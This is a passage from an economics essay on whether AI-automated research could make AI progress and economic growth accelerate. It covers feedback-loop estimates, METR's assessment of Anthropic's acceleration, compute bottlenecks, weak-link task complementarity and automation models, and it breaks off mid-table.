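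By the idea equation from the second section, a one percent rise in A changes the yearly addition to A by 1 − β percent directly, and by λ × u × c percent through AI's work in research. Progress accelerates if the sum exceeds one:

(1 − β) + λ × u × c > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

r × u × c > 1

The strength of the feedback loop is the product of three factors: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to better algorithms.

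In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it has not reached "recursive self-improvement", its term for AI that designs and builds its own successor without people. But a feedback loop can pass the threshold while it still includes people, and full automation does not guarantee passing it, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly.

### A first estimate

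Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests on one scale. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They define capability as the exponential of the index and estimate c at about 6.5, so algorithms have to become roughly 15 percent more efficient to add one point. They set r at 1, so the condition requires u to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one more index point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent, which would eventually make algorithms another 15 percent more efficient, enough to add the next point.

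One estimate of whether AI comes close uses the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. The loop strength is then about 0.56.

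This figure depends on a survey answer that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. The staff were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. They were describing only their own work, but research also needs computing power for experiments, so a fourfold gain for people raises research effort less than fourfold. The table shows how much this matters.

| Gain in staff productivity over 16 index points | Loop strength if research effort rises as much | Loop strength if labour is half of research effort |
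|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 12 times | 1.01 | 0.50 |

A survey of technical workers in general found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic staff reported a much larger gain, about 12 times, in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They used newer models, which presumably score well over 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the last row overstates their loop strength.

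However, these are averages since early 2025, and acceleration depends on how much the next index point adds. The Indian Express reports that the staff's estimate had doubled within a few months. If research effort really doubled, the loop was past the threshold during those months unless the newer model was at least 4.5 points better. The polls can't establish that it was past the threshold, but they show how the loop could be strong even when the average is low.

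Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating u from spending. Older data imply that one more index point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the same AI. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort by a percentage equal to AI's share of the budget. With a share of 10 percent, the loop strength would be only 0.1 to 0.2. To reach the threshold, AI's share would have to be about half of the budget on the higher estimate and all of it on the lower one.

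No company publishes the share of its research computing power that goes to running coding AI, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a 2026 research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, two of the economists who did the calibration call it "very loose" and a first draft.

### The return to software research

On a steady path, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort (see the second section). For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, because the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. The two growth rates are then equal, so r is 1.

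Estimates of the growth in efficiency vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from threefold to about sixfold. The highest figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold, for the whole process of developing a model. The next table still assumes that research effort triples each year, and it uses the fourfold gain in staff productivity.

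| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.92 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.18 |

On the highest estimate, the loop would already sustain itself. But that estimate covers more kinds of improvement, so the research effort behind it may also have grown more than threefold, which would lower the return.

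The calculation also assumes that progress is steady. If progress is speeding up, the growing difficulty of research has not yet caught up with the extra effort, so dividing the growth rates underestimates r. This is a problem because we most need to know r when progress is speeding up.

The estimate of c has a similar problem because it comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power. Newer models usually have both more computing power and better algorithms, so a comparison that doesn't separate the two overstates the effect of computing power. If c were 4 instead of 6.5, a one-point gain in the index would have to increase research effort by 25 percent instead of 15 percent.

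Cunningham and colleagues cite older studies of software progress by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho and by Eth and Davidson, which found that better software does not by itself make further progress accelerate. This means that β is above zero, which rules out an explosion with a constant number of human researchers but not one in which better software also supplies the researchers.

### Does research run short of computing power?

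AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments. If labour and experiments are complements, adding cheap AI labour soon stops helping, just as adding machines did in the first section's example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The response u then falls towards zero, and the feedback loop weakens as AI improves.

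In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as models do. This matters because the computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year, faster than the stock of chips. If a useful experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power, a company whose stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year can run more than three times as many experiments each year as the year before. If experiments have to match the size of the newest models, the number it can run falls by 17 to 34 percent a year.

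Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that experiments are needed to inform this debate. In the most informative experiment, a company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but this is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

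AI could also ease the shortage by choosing experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The comparison was the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

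If this carried over to company research, better choices would work like additional chips. They could also help where additional chips cannot, since the experiments ran one after another and fewer of them were needed. But the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' shows no acceleration, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023. The test also supplied the problems, which gave quick feedback, so it leaves out the choice of which problems are worth solving. It measures part of what determines u, but not how much more research a company gets done.

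Computing power for training could also limit the loop. Gundlach and colleagues find that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large models, which suggests that some new algorithms are useful only with enough computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training computation T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect, so even fully automated research could not increase capability beyond that point without more chips.

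They also offer a more hopeful reading of the same finding. Researchers may have developed algorithms for large models because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well with a fixed amount. We can't tell from past data how many such algorithms exist.

### Growth spurts

The loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, but making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total only to $50.5 million. Progress may accelerate at first, but it stalls unless AI can also improve the other process.

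Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, further work can at most double its speed. AI is likely to help most where people can easily check the results, such as making existing programs run faster, and some of these gains may run out early.

Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that takes only the low-hanging fruit. A test on NanoGPT, a small language model, is consistent with this. AI agents found ways to speed up its training cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. This suggests that spending more on today's agents adds little to the feedback loop, but newer models may be able to find harder improvements.

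In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) shows that a spurt can end even without such a division into easy and hard parts. In this model, research gets harder as progress approaches the limit of current methods. If AI's help stays equally strong, a loop with a starting strength of 1.5 drops below one once progress has covered a third of the distance to that limit. A new method could move the limit and restart the acceleration. A spurt can therefore matter a great deal, because the gains in capability remain and may be enough to find the next method.

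### Faster research without a faster economy

The capabilities that speed up AI research may differ from those that raise output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy, and only the narrow ones are part of the research loop.

Suppose each 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 0.2 percent, but reduces how much AI's broader capabilities gain from a given amount of further algorithmic progress by 0.3 percent. The growth rate of those capabilities then falls by about 0.1 percent, even as AI research accelerates. This could happen if broader capabilities need data that better algorithms can't replace, such as records of how people do a particular job.

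Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would favour software, mathematics and other areas where AI can check its own results. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. These answers are consistent with either a narrow acceleration or a broad one that firms are slow to use.

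The distinction may not last. For instance, a narrow system could discover how to learn a new job from far fewer examples, and this would quickly become a broad capability.

### What Anthropic's acceleration shows

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed staff. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, growth was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

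METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, with great uncertainty. Readers can't check this figure properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

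The measured speed-up has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses give speed-ups of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4 times.

Even if AI alone has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, the feedback loop may not be strong enough to sustain itself. As in the previous section, a loop below the threshold multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − loop strength), so a strength of 0.5 would double it. But if the loop started recently, it has had little time to raise growth, so the same speed-up would imply a stronger loop. The table compares these two cases, assuming that λ and β are 1, other research inputs triple each year, and training computation grows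 4.5-fold.

| Progress over the past year, compared with before | Loop strength if growth has settled | Loop strength if AI began to help only a year ago |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 1.9 times | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 2.8 times | 0.64 | 1.02 |

The loop passes the threshold only when the highest speed-up is combined with the most recent start. The true strength of the feedback could also be lower than any of these values. If new tools gave researchers a one-time boost in productivity, progress would speed up for a while and then slow again, as it does after a research subsidy.

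Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Training computation kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of one, this requires four to nine times as much labour, or around ten times after accounting for the growing difficulty of research.

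This is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, but METR treats those polls as very weak evidence, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The argument does bear on the dispute over experiments. If labour and computing power have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double research effort. If AI labour made algorithms improve two to three times as fast, scarce computing power has so far held research back less than those assumptions imply.

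Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also sees no clear bottleneck. METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it is not confident in its conclusion. Even without a bottleneck, the extrapolation holds only if AI's contribution keeps growing faster than research gets harder.

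Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. Because expected progress counts, a company can meet the threshold before its observed progress has doubled. Meeting it also does not show whether the loop sustains itself, since a loop strength of 0.5 could keep progress at twice its old rate permanently.

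New methods can also speed up progress without stronger feedback. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. People could have produced the same acceleration by inventing the method themselves, although AI may have helped them develop it further.

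Burtsev argues that rapid progress does not prove that the loop is past the threshold, and slower progress does not rule it out. More staff and chips can produce fast progress even when the loop is weak. A loop just past the threshold may at first look like ordinary growth, especially if each improvement takes months to reach the next model. With a strength of 1.2 and a six-month development cycle, an initial gain would take almost two years to double, however many researchers the company had.

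Data from one company could also miss a loop that runs through several, because AI companies learn from each other's publications, products and former employees. If two companies each have an internal loop strength of 0.7, and a 1 percent improvement at either one eventually brings a 0.4 percent improvement at the other, their combined loop strength is 1.1. Their progress would then accelerate, even though neither company's would accelerate alone.

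## How much do the tasks that stay human hold growth back?

Anthropic may have doubled its pace of AI research, but most of an economy's output still depends on human work. How much this slows growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε. In both the two-equation model and the network model, ε is one, so more of one task can always make up for too little of another. When ε is below one, any task that stays human can limit total output.

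### From Zeira to the Baumol model

In Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), new technology consists of machines that can replace workers in particular tasks, and firms adopt them where wages are high enough to justify the cost. Aghion and colleagues start from a simple version of this model in which ε is one. Automation then raises α, which is both capital's exponent and its share of income, and income per person grows at g_A/(1−α). If technology improves by 1.33 percent a year, raising α from one third to one half lifts growth from 2 to 2.7 percent.

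The American record doesn't fit this. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 72 percent in 2000. Between those years, capital's share of income fell from 35 to 33 percent, and growth did not speed up.

Aghion and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating tasks as complements. The mechanism comes from William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players as ever, so concerts become expensive relative to factory goods. Spending shifts towards goods and services whose productivity grows slowly. Automation can therefore spread to more tasks without raising capital's share of income, because the tasks already automated keep getting cheaper.

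Take ε = 0.5, and let machines and people each divide their effort evenly among their tasks. With f as the share of tasks that machines do, output is given by

1/Y = f²/K + (1−f)²/L

If machines are so abundant that the first term hardly matters, output is L/(1−f)². Automating half of the remaining human tasks then quadruples output, because the same people put twice as much labour into each task they still do, and only half as many of those tasks hold production back.

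For other values of ε below one, the exponent 2 becomes 1/(1−ε). If machines take over a constant share q of the remaining human tasks each year, income per person eventually grows at the rate

g = q/(1−ε)

With ε = 0.5 and q = 1 percent, growth is 2 percent a year and stays there even as the share of tasks done by machines approaches 100 percent. If people save 24 percent of output and 6 percent of capital wears out each year, capital settles at three times yearly output. Capital then earns a third of income, provided that one unit of capital does one unit of work a year.

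This is a second explanation for the steady growth since 1870, alongside the growing number of researchers. It also has a gap, because Aghion and colleagues assume the constant q without deriving it.

### What infinite productivity is worth

Complementarity also limits what AI can add by perfecting the tasks it already does. Let s now stand for the share of total costs that goes to some group of tasks, and suppose AI makes that group infinitely productive. The production function raises the output of each task to the power ρ = (ε−1)/ε and adds up the results to get Y^ρ. In competitive markets, a group's share of this sum equals its share of costs. Because ρ is negative when ε is below one, the term for infinitely productive tasks drops to zero:

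new Y^ρ = (1−s) × old Y^ρ

Taking both sides to the power 1/ρ gives the gain:

new Y / old Y = (1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. With ε = 0.5, infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of 2 percent. In a more drastic case, Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, which they put at half of all labour. Labour earns about two thirds of income, so cognitive work's share, s, is one third, and with ε = 0.3 the gain is 19 percent (the paper gives 18).

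| Share of costs made infinitely productive | Output multiple, ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones has since published an essay that uses the same argument. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the essay also gives a gain of 19 percent, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result if ε is 0.2. If ε is 0.3, the gain would be 35 percent.

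These gains are small partly because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing else. If they could move to the remaining human tasks and be as productive as the people already doing them, the gain would be much larger, and larger still once investment had caught up.

| Half of all labour's tasks become infinitely productive (ε = 0.3) | Gain in output |
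|---|---|
| Displaced workers produce nothing else | 19% |
| They move to the remaining human tasks | 48% |
| They move, and capital grows in step with output | 169% |

The last figure is the Baumol model's result when machines take over half of the remaining human tasks. An accountant will not quickly become a good electrician or nurse, so the first two rows may be more accurate for some years. Over several decades, 19 percent looks far too low even if tasks are strong complements.

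The same production function makes losses much larger than gains. With ε = 0.3, perfect software would add 0.9 percent to output, whereas losing 90 percent of existing software would cut output by about half until people found substitutes. Jones (2026) therefore warns in the lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but not the harms.

### Are tasks really complements?

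Nobody has directly measured ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti infer it from the elasticity between capital and labour, citing a literature survey with a mean of 0.3 and separate studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these figures, because they also reflect firms' ability to hand more tasks to machines when wages rise. This supports their choice of 0.3 but hardly rules out 0.1 or 0.5.

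Their other evidence is that computers' share of income in private business fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent in recent years, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* makes a similar point about investment in computers and software, which peaks at around 4 percent of gross domestic product. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

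I find this persuasive for the tasks computers have done so far. But the share of income depends on how many tasks computers do as well as on ε, and the share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s. If AI lets computers take over many more tasks, the share could rise again with no change in ε.

### How much of past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti try to measure automation's contribution to American growth. In their framework, machines and people both get better at each task, usually at different rates, and firms switch to machines when these become cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves as fast as machines do:

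TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline covers people's improvement and every other source of productivity growth.

TFP in private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti split technology into a multiplier on labour, which grew by 2.3 percent a year, and a multiplier on capital, which shrank by 1.0 percent a year. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year in that period. The Baumol formula with ε = 0.3 implies that concentrating people on fewer tasks added 1.7/0.7, or 2.4, percentage points a year to the labour multiplier's growth. Subtracting this from 2.3 percent leaves −0.1 percent a year for the baseline, so machines' lead must account for all of the TFP growth. With an average capital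 share of 35 percent, the lead must be about 3.6 percentage points a year.

This is a minimum if firms tend to automate tasks that take more labour than average. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

The figure of 1.7 percent comes from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti had its Deep Research tool list essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and then estimate how far each task was automated in different years. The average estimate for private business rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would not remove a bias that all the answers share, such as dividing factory work into more tasks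 than office or care work.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42 percent, because ever cheaper machines would have been confined to the same tasks. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 percent. The corresponding reduction in agriculture is 28 percent. If machines had taken on no new tasks after 1987, TFP growth would have been lower by 20 percent in computer manufacturing, 57 percent in motor vehicles, and 50 percent in both retail and software.

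| Assumptions for private business | Baseline, at most | Machines' lead, at least | TFP growth lost by a freeze in 1950, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| ε = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| ε = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| ε = 0.3, automation at half the measured rate | 1.1% | 0.1 points | Almost none |

The conclusion that automation mattered a great deal holds for any plausible ε, though at 0.5 productivity would have had to fall without automation. It doesn't hold if the automation rate is halved. Jones and Tonetti leave the entry for that case blank, but a lead of 0.1 points can account for only a few percent of TFP growth. The rate would be half as high if machines did 64 percent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 percent, and I doubt that a language model's list of tasks can show which figure is right. The freeze also assumes that engineers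 would have improved machines just as fast without any new tasks to use them for.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea equation with λ = 1 and β = 3, in which society spends a fixed share of output on research. Automation then speeds up by itself, because new ideas improve machines much more than people, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research.

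If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth. Jones and Tonetti put this gain at 19 percent in their January 2026 version and 13 percent in their March version, and Jones put it at 15 percent in May.

Some of the acceleration may have nothing to do with AI. To match past data, the simulation starts with a drag of 0.6 percent a year from "other" productivity, which then slowly fades to zero. The fading of this drag alone would eventually raise growth by more than the half point that growth gains in the simulation by 2075.

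In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, where they improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do, instead of 3.6. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040 (13 percent in the May slides), and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. If we count its 40 years from 2026 instead, income becomes infinite in the mid-2060s.

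We can check the difference between the two futures with a loop strength. When human tasks dwindle but never disappear, capital's share settles at 36.4 percent. Dividing this by labour's share gives 0.57, which measures how much better machines raise output once investment has responded. An extra 1 percent of ideas improves people's work by 0.5 percent and machines by 4.13 percent in the first simulation or 9.96 percent in the second. The return to research is one third, so

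loop strength = (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13)/3 = 0.95 if past patterns continue

loop strength = (0.5 + 0.57 × 9.96)/3 = 2.06 if all machines improve like computers

The second economy explodes. The first does not, but with population growth of 1 percent a year, it takes centuries to reach its long-run growth rate of 0.95/(1 − 0.95), or 19 percent a year. It is also so close to the threshold that a capital share of 38 percent would make it explode too, although this would hardly change its growth in the twenty-first century.

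### Is the last task ever automated?

What happens eventually depends on how good machines become at the task that suits them least. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three cases.

| Human tasks in the long run | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Some always remain | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve |
| Their share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stable, at about 36% | Depends on the loop strength |
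| None remain after some date | Rises to 100% | Explosive |

Output can still make a large one-time gain when some tasks always need people. If those tasks are 5 percent of the total, making the other 95 percent infinitely productive raises output 3.6-fold at ε = 0.3, before displaced workers move. After that, the tasks that still need people determine the growth rate, however few they are. If machines do eventually take over the last task and past patterns otherwise continue, income becomes infinite in about two centuries, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a seminar on the January version.

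If past patterns continue, the growth paths of all three cases are practically identical for 75 years. We therefore can't tell which case we are in from growth statistics or from the historical data that Jones and Tonetti use to fit the model.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, reaches a similar division in a different way. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do ever more complex ones. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, machines eventually reach it, automation is complete and wages collapse. If complexity has no limit and very complex tasks are common enough, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever.

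The Baumol model is an example of the second possibility. Suppose that each doubling of the complexity machines can handle removes the same fraction of the remaining human tasks, and that this complexity grows exponentially. Machines then take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, which is the constant q that Aghion and colleagues assume.

Korinek and Suh's version usefully ties the last task to the human brain, which is finite, and this favours a limit on how complex human tasks can be. Restrepo likewise assumes that a finite amount of computing power can do any human job. The main exceptions would be services such as live music, which buyers can give up if they become too expensive. I therefore think human weak links are more likely to be automated very slowly than to be permanent.

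### How fast can the weak links disappear?

The Baumol formula gives the pace of automation that a growth forecast implies. The table assumes ε = 0.3 and includes only the growth that comes from concentrating people on fewer tasks.

| Growth from automation | Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Time to halve the human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 1.7% | 41 years |
| 10% | 7% | 10 years |
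| 30% | 21% | 3.3 years |

Investment also has to keep up, because automating more tasks takes more machines. However quickly AI learns new tasks, the example economy that saves 24 percent of output can't grow more than 18 percent a year unless machines also become more productive or people save more.

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 and attributes the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti almost entirely to the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much general-purpose work. They expect people to keep some jobs for several decades, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people around 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires. Once robots can do general labour, the degree to which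 human tasks complement the rest no longer matters, and the remaining weak links are things like energy.

That last step is correct within the model, where growth explodes when no human tasks remain. The forecast about robots is much less certain. It relies partly on tests showing rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, but those tests cover work on computers, and applying the same trend to physical work is an extrapolation. Jones points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since a 2005 race between driverless vehicles. But a calibration to 1950–2023 can't show what happens if one technology learns many different tasks at once, and the computing simulation only partly covers that possibility because it still extrapolates from a single industry's past.

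Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds more specific gaps. In the simulations, an idea improves every machine task by the same percentage, but companies have strong reasons to work on whichever task is holding them back. As other tasks get cheaper, that task takes up more of total costs, and the reward for automating it grows. The model also has only one stock of ideas, so AI that improves AI cannot advance faster than technology in general, and it keeps λ and β at values from human research.

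Coey also questions the assumption that machines either replace people in a task or do not help at all. If AI makes a nurse or an electrician better at the parts of the job that stay human, people's own rate of improvement rises. Jones and Tonetti set this rate at 0.5 percent a year by introspection, and it is the long-run growth rate if the weak links are permanent. If tools raised it to 3 percent, growth would settle at 3 percent even with the same weak links.

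Most of these changes would make growth faster. Coey concedes that they are much easier to propose than to model, and we don't know how large their effects would be. The simulation based on past patterns still seems to me more like a lower estimate than a central one, unless ε or the measured automation rate is too high.

### Weak links inside research

Research also consists of tasks, and some of them may stay slow. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) finds that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold progress back. The next table applies the weak-link production function to research effort, with ε = 0.5 and the other research inputs unchanged.

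| AI tasks' share of research costs | AI ten times as productive as before | AI infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times the effort | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

A field like cancer treatment, where trials on patients take years, may belong near the top of the table, and parts of software design near the bottom. In the top row, going from a tenfold advantage to an infinite one adds almost nothing. Benjamin Jones calls the value of such improvements the "marginal returns to intelligence". These returns differ so much between fields that a higher score on an AI test is, by itself, little help in predicting the pace of discovery.

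The resulting gains in technology are smaller still, because ideas get harder to find. With the economy-wide return of 0.32, five times the research effort eventually raises technology by 67 percent, and 1.4 times the effort raises it by about 12 percent.

Weak links could also prevent the six-year explosion that Davidson and colleagues simulated, because it depends partly on sectors where AI does only 5 percent of the work. If ε is 0.5 in those sectors and AI's share of tasks stays fixed, even unlimited AI labour raises effort there by about 5 percent in total. Their contribution soon fades, leaving only a software loop that is exactly at the threshold.

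Davidson and colleagues find that the explosion survives if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. A simplified calculation shows how fast that might be. Suppose better software gives a research sector 1 percent more AI labour and also removes half a percent of the tasks that people still do there. With ε = 0.5, the Baumol formula multiplies that half percent by two, so the limit that people place on research effort also rises by 1 percent. Because the limit rises as fast as AI labour, AI labour keeps its full effect. If each 1 percent of AI labour removes only a quarter of a percent of the human tasks, the loop through that sector has half its full strength, and if it removes none, the loop dies out.

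The requirement is stricter when ε is lower. If ε is 0.3, each 1 percent increase in AI labour has to remove 0.7 percent of the remaining human tasks. With AI labour doubling every year, people would have to hand over almost 40 percent of their remaining tasks annually, including those in chip factories and laboratories. Since 1950, people in private business have handed over 1.7 percent of their remaining tasks a year.

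## Does automation correct itself or speed itself up?

The Baumol formula takes the pace of automation as given, but that pace depends on wages, the price of machines and what inventors choose to work on. Automation changes all three, which may slow further automation or speed it up.

### New tasks for people

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, model an economy in which inventors can either build a machine for a task that people do now or create a new task in which people have an advantage over machines. Automatic switches replaced telephone operators, for example, while web designers do work that did not exist before the internet.

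Suppose people do 60 percent of tasks and earn 60 percent of income. Machines then take over a further 6 percent of tasks, and output rises by 2 percent. Labour's share of income drops to 54 percent, so total wages fall by 8 percent while capital income rises by 17 percent. Workers are now 22 percent cheaper relative to machines. The next machine therefore saves less money, and a new task that uses people becomes more profitable. Inventors switch to creating new tasks, which raises the demand for labour and restores its share.

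A simplified version of the model shows when this correction works. It includes only today's cost savings, whereas inventors in the full model consider future profits. It also sets ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to one. Each new task replaces the oldest one, so the number of tasks stays constant. People do the newest tasks, a share h of the total, and machines do the rest. Machines are equally productive in every task, while a person is e^γ times as productive in the newest task as in the oldest.

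Let R be the yearly return that investors need on a unit of capital, including wear, and let A be the yearly output of a unit of capital if machines did everything. Measured in logarithms, a machine-made task then costs μ = log(R/A). Competition keeps the average log cost of all tasks equal to the log price of output, which we can set to zero. Human tasks must therefore cost −μ(1−h)/h on average. The oldest human task costs γh/2 more than that, and the newest γh/2 less. Comparing these costs with μ gives

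saving from automating the oldest human task = γh/2 − μ/h

saving from a new human task = γh/2 + μ/h

The table divides the second saving by the first, with γ = 1.

| People's share of tasks | Reward for a new task relative to automation, R 10% above A | The same, R 10% below A |
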